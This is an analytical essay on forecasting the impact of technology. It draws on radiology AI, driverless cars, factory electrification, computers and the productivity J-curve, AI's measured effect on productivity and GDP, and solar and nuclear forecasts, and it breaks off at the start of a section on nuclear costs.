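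Hospitals also have a financial reason to keep their radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, so a hospital that replaced its radiologists would save their salaries but lose this income. The data firm MedScout found that payment determines which imaging tools spread, and that hospitals buy them to handle more scans with their existing staff (Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026)).

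Payment can also spread a tool that doesn't help. From 2001, Medicare paid radiologists an extra $7 for each mammogram on which they used an early kind of detection software, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74% of mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software carried out 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. A forecaster in 2010 who relied entirely on commercial data and took the 74% as proof of the software's value would have been badly wrong.

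Even perfect reading software would leave most of the job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Suppose AI took over all the interpretation, and the other work grew in line with the number of scans. To keep every radiologist employed, the number of scans would have to rise by a factor of

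1 ÷ (1 − 0.36) = 1.56

There is a precedent for an increase of 56%. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists worked much faster. At one Vancouver hospital, their productivity on CT scans rose by 98%. Doctors responded to quicker results by ordering more scans, and US imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

But the answer depends heavily on the 36% figure. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans, much like Hinton's former student. If reading takes 80% of a radiologist's time, the number of scans would have to rise fivefold.

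Gans argues that radiologists' good fortune should make people more confident that AI won't displace workers in general, because this job looked so vulnerable. I would expect radiologists to keep their jobs for now even if AI displaced many other workers, because public insurers require a physician. So their continued employment is fairly weak evidence about jobs with no such rule. Hinton made a related point about call centres, where he thinks cheaper service won't lead people to call much more often.

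### What the screening trials change

Early mammography software failed, which was a good reason to doubt its successors. A large Swedish trial has since removed much of that doubt. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, one radiologist read each mammogram, and a second read only those that software scored as highest risk. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

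This evidence comes from a working screening service instead of a benchmark, so it answers the objection that AI succeeds only in the laboratory. It doesn't show that a hospital can do without radiologists, because at least one read every mammogram. The saving came from dropping the second reading, and most American clinics already use only one reader.

Even if AI cut the time radiologists spend reading every kind of scan by 44%, it would free about 16% of their working time, because reading is 36% of the job. Their caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so their total work would still have increased by about 5% (1.25 × 0.84 = 1.05).

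Two developments in 2026 went further than the Swedish trial. In June the FDA gave priority status, though not yet authorisation, to a tool that drafts whole reports on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). In September the company Vara obtained European certification for software that can report normal breast scans without a radiologist looking at them, according to Blake (*Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, 2026). Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" (AuntMinnie, *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*). His need to balance a budget gives him a reason to favour replacement, but for routine screening his view is much easier to defend than it was in 2016.

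### Promises of driverless cars

Hinton was one researcher speaking off the cuff. The forecasts about cars came from companies, often in announcements to investors, and they had dates:

| Who and when | Promise | Date promised | Outcome | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Test rides with a safety driver in 2017, without one in 2020 | 0 or +3 |
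| Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Not met | At least +6 |
| Ford, 2016 | Ride-hailing cars with no steering wheel | 2021 | Its self-driving partner closed in 2022 | At least +5 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Not met | At least +5 |
| General Motors, 2017 | A robotaxi service in big cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 | +3 |
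| Waymo, 2018 | Enough cars for a million rides a day | 2022 | About 57,000 rides a day in early 2026 | At least +4 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | A small service began in Texas in 2025, with staff on board | At least +6 |

(Waymo is the company that grew out of Google's project. A safety driver is an employee who sits in the car ready to take over.)

Every clear error was a forecast that came too early, but these are famous promises, and journalists remember bold ones. Some developers were more careful. Gill Pratt, who led Toyota's research institute, correctly said in January 2017 that no company was close to a car that could drive itself anywhere.

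On a generous reading, Brin's promise is the most accurate in the table, because members of the public around Phoenix rode in Google's cars in 2017. But those cars had a safety driver in the front seat, so the rides saved no labour. The date that matters for an impact forecast is October 2020, when Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area.

### Waymo's growth since 2020

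The service began small. Waymo said that in early 2020 it was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which only 5–10% had no safety driver. That is 50 to 200 driverless rides a week, after more than a decade of work.

| Date | Paid rides per week | Where |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | The same three areas |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | Those three and Austin |
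| February 2026 | 400,000 | Those four, Atlanta and Miami |

Waymo gave about 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and aimed to reach a million a week by the end of 2026. From the top of the 2020 range to February 2026, driverless rides grew about 2,000-fold, doubling roughly every six and a half months.

Waymo's safety record is good. The company calculated that, over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo made the comparison itself, and its passengers had rarely travelled on motorways by then, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to the method alone.

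Waymo's numbers are still small relative to the wider economy. Uber handled about 38 million trips a day worldwide in late 2025, including deliveries, which is more than 600 times Waymo's total. If Waymo kept tripling every year, it would need about six years to reach that figure.

### Forecasting from one kind of evidence

The table shows what two hypothetical forecasters would probably have concluded at three dates. One listened only to developers, and the other looked only at sales, usage and jobs.

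| Date and field | Developers alone | Commercial data alone | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, radiology | No need to train more radiologists | Few tools and no loss of jobs | More tools and more radiologists |
| 2016, cars | Robotaxis common by about 2021 | No market | One small service near Phoenix |
| 2021, radiology | AI reads scans better by 2026 | Many more tools, still no loss of jobs | More tools and a worse shortage |
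| 2021, cars | $50 billion a year for Cruise by 2030 | A failing industry | Cruise closed, while Waymo grew very fast |
| 2026, radiology | AI reads nearly all scans one day | The shortage continues | Open |
| 2026, cars | A million Waymo rides a week by December | Rides triple each year | Open |

The commercial data gave the better forecast in three of the four cases that are now settled. Radiology is one of the three, but only if the forecaster looked at jobs. A forecaster who looked at the number of authorised tools, which is also commercial data, could easily have predicted heavy job losses.

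The exception is cars in 2021. By then most of the promised dates had passed or were about to, Uber and Lyft had sold their self-driving divisions, and Waymo's public service covered a few suburbs. Imagine a sceptic who started from 200 driverless rides a week and allowed for tenfold growth in five years. The forecast would have been 2,000 rides a week by early 2026, too low by a factor of 200. At the rate rides actually grew, this is an error of about −4 years:

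ln(1/200) ÷ ln(3.55) ≈ −4.2

Most of the believers in the first table were wrong by three to six years or more. This sceptic, relying on low ridership, was wrong about Waymo by about as many years as the believers who relied on developers' dates. But a sceptic who used the same ridership data to forecast only that driverless cars would not put many drivers out of work by 2026 was right.

Waymo's low ridership in 2021 was weak evidence about its prospects. The company had few cars and ran them in a small area, so it would have given few rides whether its technology was nearly ready or hopeless. Its decision to run cars without a driver was better evidence, because a company that doubted its software would have had good reason to keep one. But it wasn't conclusive, since Cruise also removed its drivers, and General Motors later ended Cruise's robotaxi program.

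### Rare failures and the step to a paid service

In October 2015 Google sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin alone in a car with no steering wheel. Waymo needed another five years to offer driverless rides to the public in one area, and more than three years after that to reach 50,000 rides a week. A service takes longer to develop than a demonstration because it has to handle almost everything that happens on a road, not just one successful trip.

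Proving that it can do so takes an enormous amount of driving. If a car covers *n* miles without a fatal crash, the highest death rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ *n*. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, at the research organisation RAND, worked through the problem in 2016. To show that it was at least as safe, a driverless fleet would have to cover

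3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years. None of the developers' dates from 2016 left time for that, so companies had to start services before they could prove this, and regulators had to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

One failure can matter more than millions of ordinary miles. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because officials said the company had withheld video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars passed stopped school buses, and the same month many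 of its cars came to a halt in San Francisco when a power cut put out the traffic lights.

Radiology has a similar difficulty. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, points out that software that outperforms a skilled radiologist on average will still make some mistakes that no human would (Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*). Somebody has to check for these mistakes, which uses up part of the time the software saves.

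In both fields, when a developer accepts liability for its system's mistakes, it is a useful sign that a demonstration is turning into a service. Waymo is responsible for how its cars drive, whereas a Tesla owner using the company's supervised software must watch the road and take over. The maker of IDx-DR, a test for diabetic eye disease that works without a doctor, promises to compensate clinics for the test's errors if they follow the instructions. It can make this promise because the instructions limit the test to adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease and require two sharp photographs of the eye. Waymo also started within narrow limits, in a few sunny suburbs that it had mapped in detail.

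## Electric motors and computers: gains that took decades to reach the statistics

Electricity and computers took decades to have a clear effect on national productivity, even though both found paying customers early on. Economists who expect AI to have a large effect often cite these cases to explain why the effect hardly shows in productivity figures yet.

The economic historian Paul David compared computers to electric motors in 1990, when computers had spread through American offices without any visible gain in productivity. He argued that anyone looking for the effect of electricity in 1900 would have been just as disappointed.

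### Factory electrification, 1881 to 1929

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, restated the case. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations, built for electric lighting, in 1881. Factories probably began driving machinery with electricity in 1883, according to Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*. The two accounts together give this picture of American manufacturing:

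| Year | Electric share of factory power | Yearly growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 1899 | About 5% | 1.4% |
| 1909 | About 25% | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% |

By 1919 electricity supplied more than half of factory power, yet productivity growth had slowed for three decades in a row. Output per hour rose by 72% over the next ten years, whereas a forecaster who extended the latest trend would have expected a rise of about 12%.

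The surge was also broad. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) divided manufacturing into 14 industry groups and found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of them.

### From one shaft to a motor on each machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power to each machine. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room.

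At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some owners switched to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines. This typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel for power made up at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

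The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order they were used. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy parts anywhere in the building, and the building could be lighter and easier to extend. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised reports from manufacturers who had adopted electric drive. Output had often risen by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

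Even so, Devine concludes that unit drive didn't become the main form of electric drive until after the First World War. Few owners wanted to scrap a steam plant that still worked, and toolmakers had to redesign their machines to take a motor. Cheap electricity from utilities also came late. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought it for 57%.

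The electric share of factory power was therefore a poor measure of progress, much like the share of code that AI writes. A motor that turned an old shaft counted as much as one in a redesigned factory.

Unit drive probably doesn't explain the whole surge either. If every electrified factory had switched to it during the 1920s and gained 30%, output per hour across manufacturing would have risen by about 23% (0.78 × 30%), far less than 72%. Redesigned factories may have gained much more than the early reports suggested, but David and Wright also point to the labour market. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently, at a time nobody could have predicted from the technology alone.

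### Solow's remark and the revival of the 1990s

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox.

| Period | Yearly growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1950–1972 | 3.1% |
| 1972–1988 | 1.3% |
| 1988–1996 | 0.8% |
| 1995–2004 | About 3% |
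| 2005–2019 | About 1.5% |

(The first three rates come from the official data that David had in 2000.)

In the 1980s, computers were not yet used widely enough to raise national productivity much. They provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that computer hardware and software together added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth between 1987 and 1993.

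Productivity growth picked up from about 1995, and some people saw the change before the data showed it. In July 1996 Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan told Congress that computers and telecommunications had "fundamentally changed the structure of the American economy". At the time, official figures put productivity growth near its lowest rate since the war. A forecaster who relied on those figures would have done worse than one who believed Greenspan.

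Many economists were slower to accept the change. In January 2000, about five years into the revival, David wrote that even the optimists among them were still waiting to see whether it would last.

The statistics themselves were part of the problem. David's figure for 1988–1996 was 0.8% a year, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (2026) gives about 1.5% for 1987–1995. The periods differ only slightly, so later revisions probably account for most of the gap. In 1999, for example, the US government began counting software purchases as investment instead of a running cost, which raised measured output.

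Productivity growth halved after 2004, even as smartphones and cloud computing arrived. An optimist who expected the earlier rate of 3% a year to continue would have overestimated output per hour in 2019 by about 25%.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the payroll study of young workers, developed one explanation for these delays with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. It concerns general purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. A firm that adopts one has to train its staff and reorganise their work. National accounts record the machines it buys as investment, but mostly leave out the hours it spends on these changes.

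Measured productivity falls at first because people are working on something that doesn't count as output. It rises later, when the firm benefits from that unrecorded investment. On a graph, the line dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. In years 1 and 2, ten of them redesign the firm's methods instead of producing goods. In year 3 they return to production, and the new methods raise everyone's output by 10%.

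| Year | Goods produced | Value of redesign work, at cost | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with redesign work included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10m | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9m | $1m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9m | $1m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $11m | $0 | $110,000 | $110,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in year 1 and jumps by 22% in year 3, although the real gain is only 10%.

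If the redesign had failed and the ten workers had gone back to the old methods in year 3, measured output per worker would still have risen by 11%, from $90,000 to $100,000. The figures for years 1 and 2 would have been the same as in the successful case. So a dip doesn't show that a gain is coming, and a recovery shows that it has arrived only if productivity passes its old level (or, in a growing economy, its old trend).

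The J-curve can also hide only a limited amount of productivity growth. Uncounted work slows measured growth only while its share of working hours is rising, which is why the example shows no further fall in year 2. To hide one percentage point of productivity growth every year for five years, uncounted work would have to take up another 1% of all hours each year. By the fifth year, the equivalent of about 8 million American workers would be training or reorganising, and a survey of employers ought to be able to detect that.

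### Objections to arguing from a lag

David chose electricity knowing that it had succeeded. A list of technologies whose gains came late leaves out those whose gains never came, so it can't show how often a disappointing technology recovers. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years without making supersonic travel common. Early mammography software also spread widely without delivering the promised benefits.

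David accepted much of this. He warned that the statistical resemblance between electricity and computers might be a coincidence, and he used it only to argue that it was too soon in 1990 to be disappointed in computers. Productivity growth revived a few years later, which supported his view. But he gave no date or growth rate, so his argument can't be scored as a forecast.

Jack Triplett, another economist, objected that the comparison was of little use because computers had become cheaper much faster than electricity had. David replied with Sichel's estimates, in which the real price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993 and that of electric power by 7.0% a year from 1899 to 1948. David admitted that those periods are hardly alike. His better reply was that the pace of the gains depended on how easily firms could reorganize around the new machine, which a lower price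 doesn't determine.

A more serious problem is that a lag can explain any absence of evidence. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) attributes AI's minimal effect on aggregate productivity to low adoption. Baily, Byrne and colleagues note that economies have historically absorbed revolutionary technologies slowly. Both points are reasonable, but a believer could still make them after five or twenty years of flat productivity. If believers and sceptics consider flat productivity equally likely this year, observing it has a likelihood ratio of one and favours neither view. The lag explanation is testable only if its supporters say what should happen first, and by when.

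### How to tell a slow success from a failure

National productivity figures couldn't have settled the question for electricity in 1904. A technology's effect on the whole economy is roughly the share of production that uses it multiplied by the gain for each user. Electricity supplied 11% of factory power that year. Even if electric motors had raised productivity by 25% wherever they were used, manufacturing productivity would have been less than 3% higher, which is about 0.1% a year since 1883. Nobody could have detected so small a gain at the time, and John Kendrick didn't publish the productivity series in the first table until 1961.

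Users' results were better evidence. Crocker's reports described large gains at individual plants, though satisfied customers were probably more eager to report than disappointed ones. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, who had paid for electric drive, said he would have installed it even if it used several times as much power as shafts and belts. Suppliers were also spending money on the change, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their products for unit drive.

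By contrast, clinics adopted early mammography software quickly because Medicare paid them to, but their patients didn't benefit. Large gains among users suggest that a slowly adopted technology's wider benefits are only delayed, whereas a lack of gains after fast adoption suggests that the technology has failed.

Software developers produce more with AI, though how much more depends heavily on the measure, but Danish workers who used chatbots had no detectable change in earnings or hours. Even if AI's gains do arrive after a delay, the histories of electric motors and computers don't establish how long that delay will be.

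### Has AI raised US productivity?

US productivity growth has picked up. CSIS, a Washington think tank, puts it at about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% since 2022. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He estimated that productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2025, about twice the average rate over the previous decade.

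The Economist estimated only 1.9% for the same year, in an article that The Nightly republished as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The two estimates differ by 0.8 percentage points, which is more than some economists think AI has added in total.

CSIS doubts that technology caused the pickup. In the late 1990s, output growth rose from about 3% to 5% a year. Since 2022, output has grown at roughly its old pace while hours worked have grown much more slowly. CSIS attributes this to firms that kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let their workforces shrink. The industries that held on to the most workers later cut hours the most, while none of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries would make those cuts.

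The contrast with the 1990s doesn't rule AI out, because slower growth in hours could also be a sign of AI replacing workers. The industry comparison is the stronger part of that argument, because if AI were responsible, the most exposed industries should have changed the most. But the detailed productivity data end in 2024, so they wouldn't show any later effect.

CSIS also cites a measure of total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Adjusted for how hard firms worked their existing staff and equipment, it grew by 0.07% in the year to March 2026. That is strong evidence against a large economy-wide gain so far, but losses at some firms could have offset gains at others.

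Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They judged AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far and thought the recent pickup in productivity probably had causes older than generative AI, but they still expect large and lasting effects eventually.

Narrower data are more hopeful. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows productivity in that sector growing much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. The sector includes software companies, where one would expect AI to help first, but it is small. If productivity growth rises by four percentage points in an industry that produces 5% of output, national productivity growth rises by only 0.2 points. The gains of the 1920s, by contrast, reached almost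 every branch of manufacturing.

Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). Those remarks are weaker evidence than output figures because executives who have spent heavily on AI have a reason to praise it.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gave one of the few numerical estimates. In July 2026 he estimated that AI had added a total of about 0.5 percentage points to productivity since 2019, as Feng reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (2026). Productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that time, or about 14% in all, so AI would account for roughly one thirtieth of the growth.

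Furman described some firms as on the falling part of the J-curve, because they had hired people to explore AI but weren't yet producing more. Most firms hadn't used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% had worked out how to gain from it. If those 10% produced a tenth of national output and each gained 5%, the total gain would be 0.5% of national output, which matches his estimate. This is only a consistency check, because he gave no figure for the average gain.

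Brynjolfsson has a $400 bet with the economist Robert Gordon on productivity growth in the 2020s (Marketplace, 2025). He wins if growth averages more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth has averaged about 2.1% for more than six years, so he needs only about 1.3% a year through 2029. He could win even if AI contributed almost nothing, so the result will provide little evidence of who was right about AI.

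### Data centres and GDP

AI can raise GDP without making anyone more productive, because building data centres counts as investment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending came to 1.3% of GDP. Imported equipment made up about one percentage point of that, and imports don't add to GDP, so the buildout raised GDP by about 0.3%. With the stock market boom included, the gain was about 0.6%.

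These figures are much smaller than an earlier, widely repeated one. Furman calculated in Fortune (2025) that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That calculation breaks growth down by source but doesn't estimate what growth would have been without the boom. Furman noted at the time that, without it, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the difference. The 2026 estimate is the better guide to AI's effect on GDP because it allows for such changes, though it depends on one model and on his assumption that 75% of the extra investment was imported.

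Furman left any productivity gains out of the calculation and called the signs of them "debatable and not large". His 0.3% measures the effect of building data centres, so it would be the same if the AI running in them turned out to be useless.

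## Solar and nuclear power: forecasts that missed in opposite directions

Solar panels and nuclear reactors both spread quickly at first, and official forecasters badly misjudged how far each would go. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected that the world would have 180 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2024. It had more than 2,200. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) projected at least 825 GW of American nuclear capacity by 2000, and the country ended up with just under 100. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large reactor.)

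The solar forecast was too low by a factor of about 12, and the nuclear forecast was too high by a factor of at least 8. Sales were growing fast in both industries, so sales figures alone couldn't have been used to predict that the errors would run in opposite directions, and costs were a better guide.

### The IEA's solar projections

The IEA publishes new projections every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. The editions from 2002 to 2010 put solar additions in 2015 at 1–5 GW, and the actual figure was about 50 GW, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by Greenpeace. Later editions started from higher levels and mostly repeated the error:

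| Edition | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW in total in 2024 | Reached in January 2015 |
| 2015 | Yearly additions stay below their 2013 level until at least 2035 | 97 GW added in 2017, more than twice the 2014 figure |
| 2018 | Yearly additions fall to 90 GW by 2035 | 697 GW added in 2025 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | Yearly additions peak at 657 GW in 2040 | 697 GW added in 2025 |
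| 2025 | 540–650 GW a year on average to 2035 | Open |

pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* reported that the 2010 projection was nine years late. After a record year, the 2018 edition projected a long, slow decline (pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). Even the net-zero scenario, which Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University discussed in pv magazine, peaked below the level the industry has already reached. The 2025 edition's range is again close to the current level (TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*).

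The 697 GW figure comes from *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) and measures what the panels can produce in full sun. Some countries instead report what the grid connection can carry, which in China's latest plan is about 30% less. That difference could explain why 2025 appears to exceed the net-zero scenario's peak, but it is too small to explain an outcome nearly eight times the 2018 edition's figure for 2035.

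### Why the forecasts stayed low

Koomey pointed out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data, then projected roughly constant annual solar additions from there.

Suppose yearly additions grow by 30% a year, and a forecaster always expects them to stay flat. The forecast for next year is 23% too low, which looks like an ordinary miss. The five-year forecast is too low by a factor of 3.7, and the ten-year forecast by a factor of almost 14. Publishing a new edition every year keeps the short-term error small but doesn't improve the long-term forecast.

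A chart of total capacity makes the sharp slowdown in the forecast hard to see, because the total rises even if annual additions are flat. The world had about 400 GW of solar at the end of 2017. If 97 GW were added every year, the total would grow by 24% in the first year but by less than 8% in the tenth.

Moderate errors in the growth rate also compound. Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, found that the IEA expected growth of 16–32% a year between 1998 and 2010, while the actual average was 38%. At 19% a year, which is within the IEA's range, capacity grows to 5.7 times its starting level in a decade, compared with 25 times at 38%. Forecasters who underestimated AI revenue in 2025 made the same kind of mistake over a much shorter period.

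### The IEA's defence

Fatih Birol, the agency's head, answered critics in 2015 by saying that its projections reflect the government support in place when it makes them, and rise if governments do more. The agency developed this argument in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, written after the 2018 edition. It calculated that the combined policy goals of the US, the EU, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW of solar a year, and warned that without more ambition the market might stagnate or decline.

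Policies did change a great deal. In 2008 China set a solar target of 1.8 GW for 2020, and by the end of 2016 it had raised that target to 105 GW. A projection that holds policy fixed can't include such an increase. But governments find it easier to raise targets when panels get cheaper, so anyone using a fixed-policy projection as a forecast has to add a guess about how policy will respond. Koomey also argued that if policy had caused the past growth, keeping the same policies should have let growth continue rather than stopping it at once.

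The assumption of fixed policies can't fully explain the low solar forecasts, because commercial forecasters, who were free to make other assumptions, also forecast too little. In 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120–125 GW through 2024, and the industry passed that almost immediately (PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*). Birol had also said that solar was "on the dot" in the agency's climate-driven scenario, which assumes strong support. But in *Hits and Misses*, Pielke reviewed the LUT team's data on such scenarios and found that actual solar additions were far above them. Nuclear generation had fallen short of all these scenarios since 2010.

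The IEA did consider exponential growth, and thought it implausible. It calculated that if additions kept growing at 27% a year from 97 GW in 2017, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. The industry added about 135 GW in 2020, so a forecast of no growth was slightly closer that year than the extrapolation. By 2025 the comparison looked very different:

97 × 1.27⁸ ≈ 656 GW

That is within 6% of the 697 GW that Jäger-Waldau counted, whereas the no-growth forecast was too low by a factor of seven. After three years, though, the no-growth method had looked like the better of the two.

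### Wright's law

Forecasters had a better tool for costs. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost(*x*) = cost(*x*₀) × (*x* ÷ *x*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *x*₀ is the total produced so far, *x* is the total at some later date, and *b* measures how quickly producers learn. Each doubling of total production cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*).

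Creutzig gives a fall of about 23% per doubling for solar modules, which makes *b* about 0.38. World solar capacity grew tenfold between 2010 and 2017, or 3.3 doublings, so the predicted cost in 2017 is

10^(−0.38) ≈ 0.42

of the 2010 cost, a fall of 58%. According to the IEA, solar costs fell by about two thirds in just the last five of those years, so the rule was, if anything, too cautious.

Applying the rule to the 2018 projection also reveals a problem. Adding about 95 GW a year from 2018 to 2035 would increase the world's solar capacity from 400 GW to roughly 2,100 GW. That is 2.4 doublings, enough to cut the cost of modules by almost half. The IEA was in effect projecting that annual installations would stay flat even as modules became far cheaper.

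Moore's law is a simpler alternative in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two rules are hard to tell apart while production grows steadily. If production grows 38% a year, capacity doubles every 2.2 years, so a 23% fall per doubling equals a fall of about 11% a year.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the yearly version on 53 technologies. Using only the data available before various past dates, they extended each technology's average rate of change and compared the result with what happened. The errors grew predictably with the length of the forecast, and the pattern was similar across technologies after adjusting for how erratic each one's costs had been. This let them attach probabilities to new forecasts, such as a 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

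Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used a version of Wright's law that gives a range of likely costs. In earlier tests, the method produced about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead, and the size of the errors closely matched what it predicted. Way and colleagues also examined 2,905 projections from the large models that inform climate policy. On average, these projected that solar system costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected a fall of 6% a year or more. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, a total fall of 80% over the decade, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

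These results are impressive, but they're about cost. When Way and colleagues tested their method on solar, they supplied the amount of solar that people went on to install, which a forecaster in 2010 wouldn't have known. The IEA could have used Wright's law to see that its cost assumptions were too high for a given amount of production, but not to forecast how much production to expect.

Wright's law also has only a small advantage over the simple yearly trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Agreement between them adds little confidence. Way and colleagues also stress that most technologies don't get steadily cheaper. After inflation, coal costs about what it did 140 years ago, and nuclear power has become more expensive.

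### "Too cheap to meter"

The most famous forecast about nuclear power came from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 he told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter".

Strauss's speech was about fission, which splits atoms and powers every commercial reactor. Defenders of the industry have argued that he meant fusion, which joins atoms together. The AEC had a secret fusion programme that he supported and couldn't mention. Thomas Wellock, historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined this defence in the agency's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found nothing in Strauss's papers to support it. A few days after the speech, radio interviewers asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and added that the day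 might be "close at hand". When he discussed fusion publicly in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

Critics have a weaker case when they treat the remark as the industry's promise. Strauss told his audience that he was speaking for himself, and the remark annoyed power companies. The president of one called the idea "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. His argument still holds. Building the plant typically accounts for 60–70% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so even with free fuel, customers would still have to pay most of the bill.

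Strauss's forecast had no deadline beyond the lifetime of his listeners' children. The government's forecasts of capacity are much easier to score.

### Official forecasts and what reactors cost

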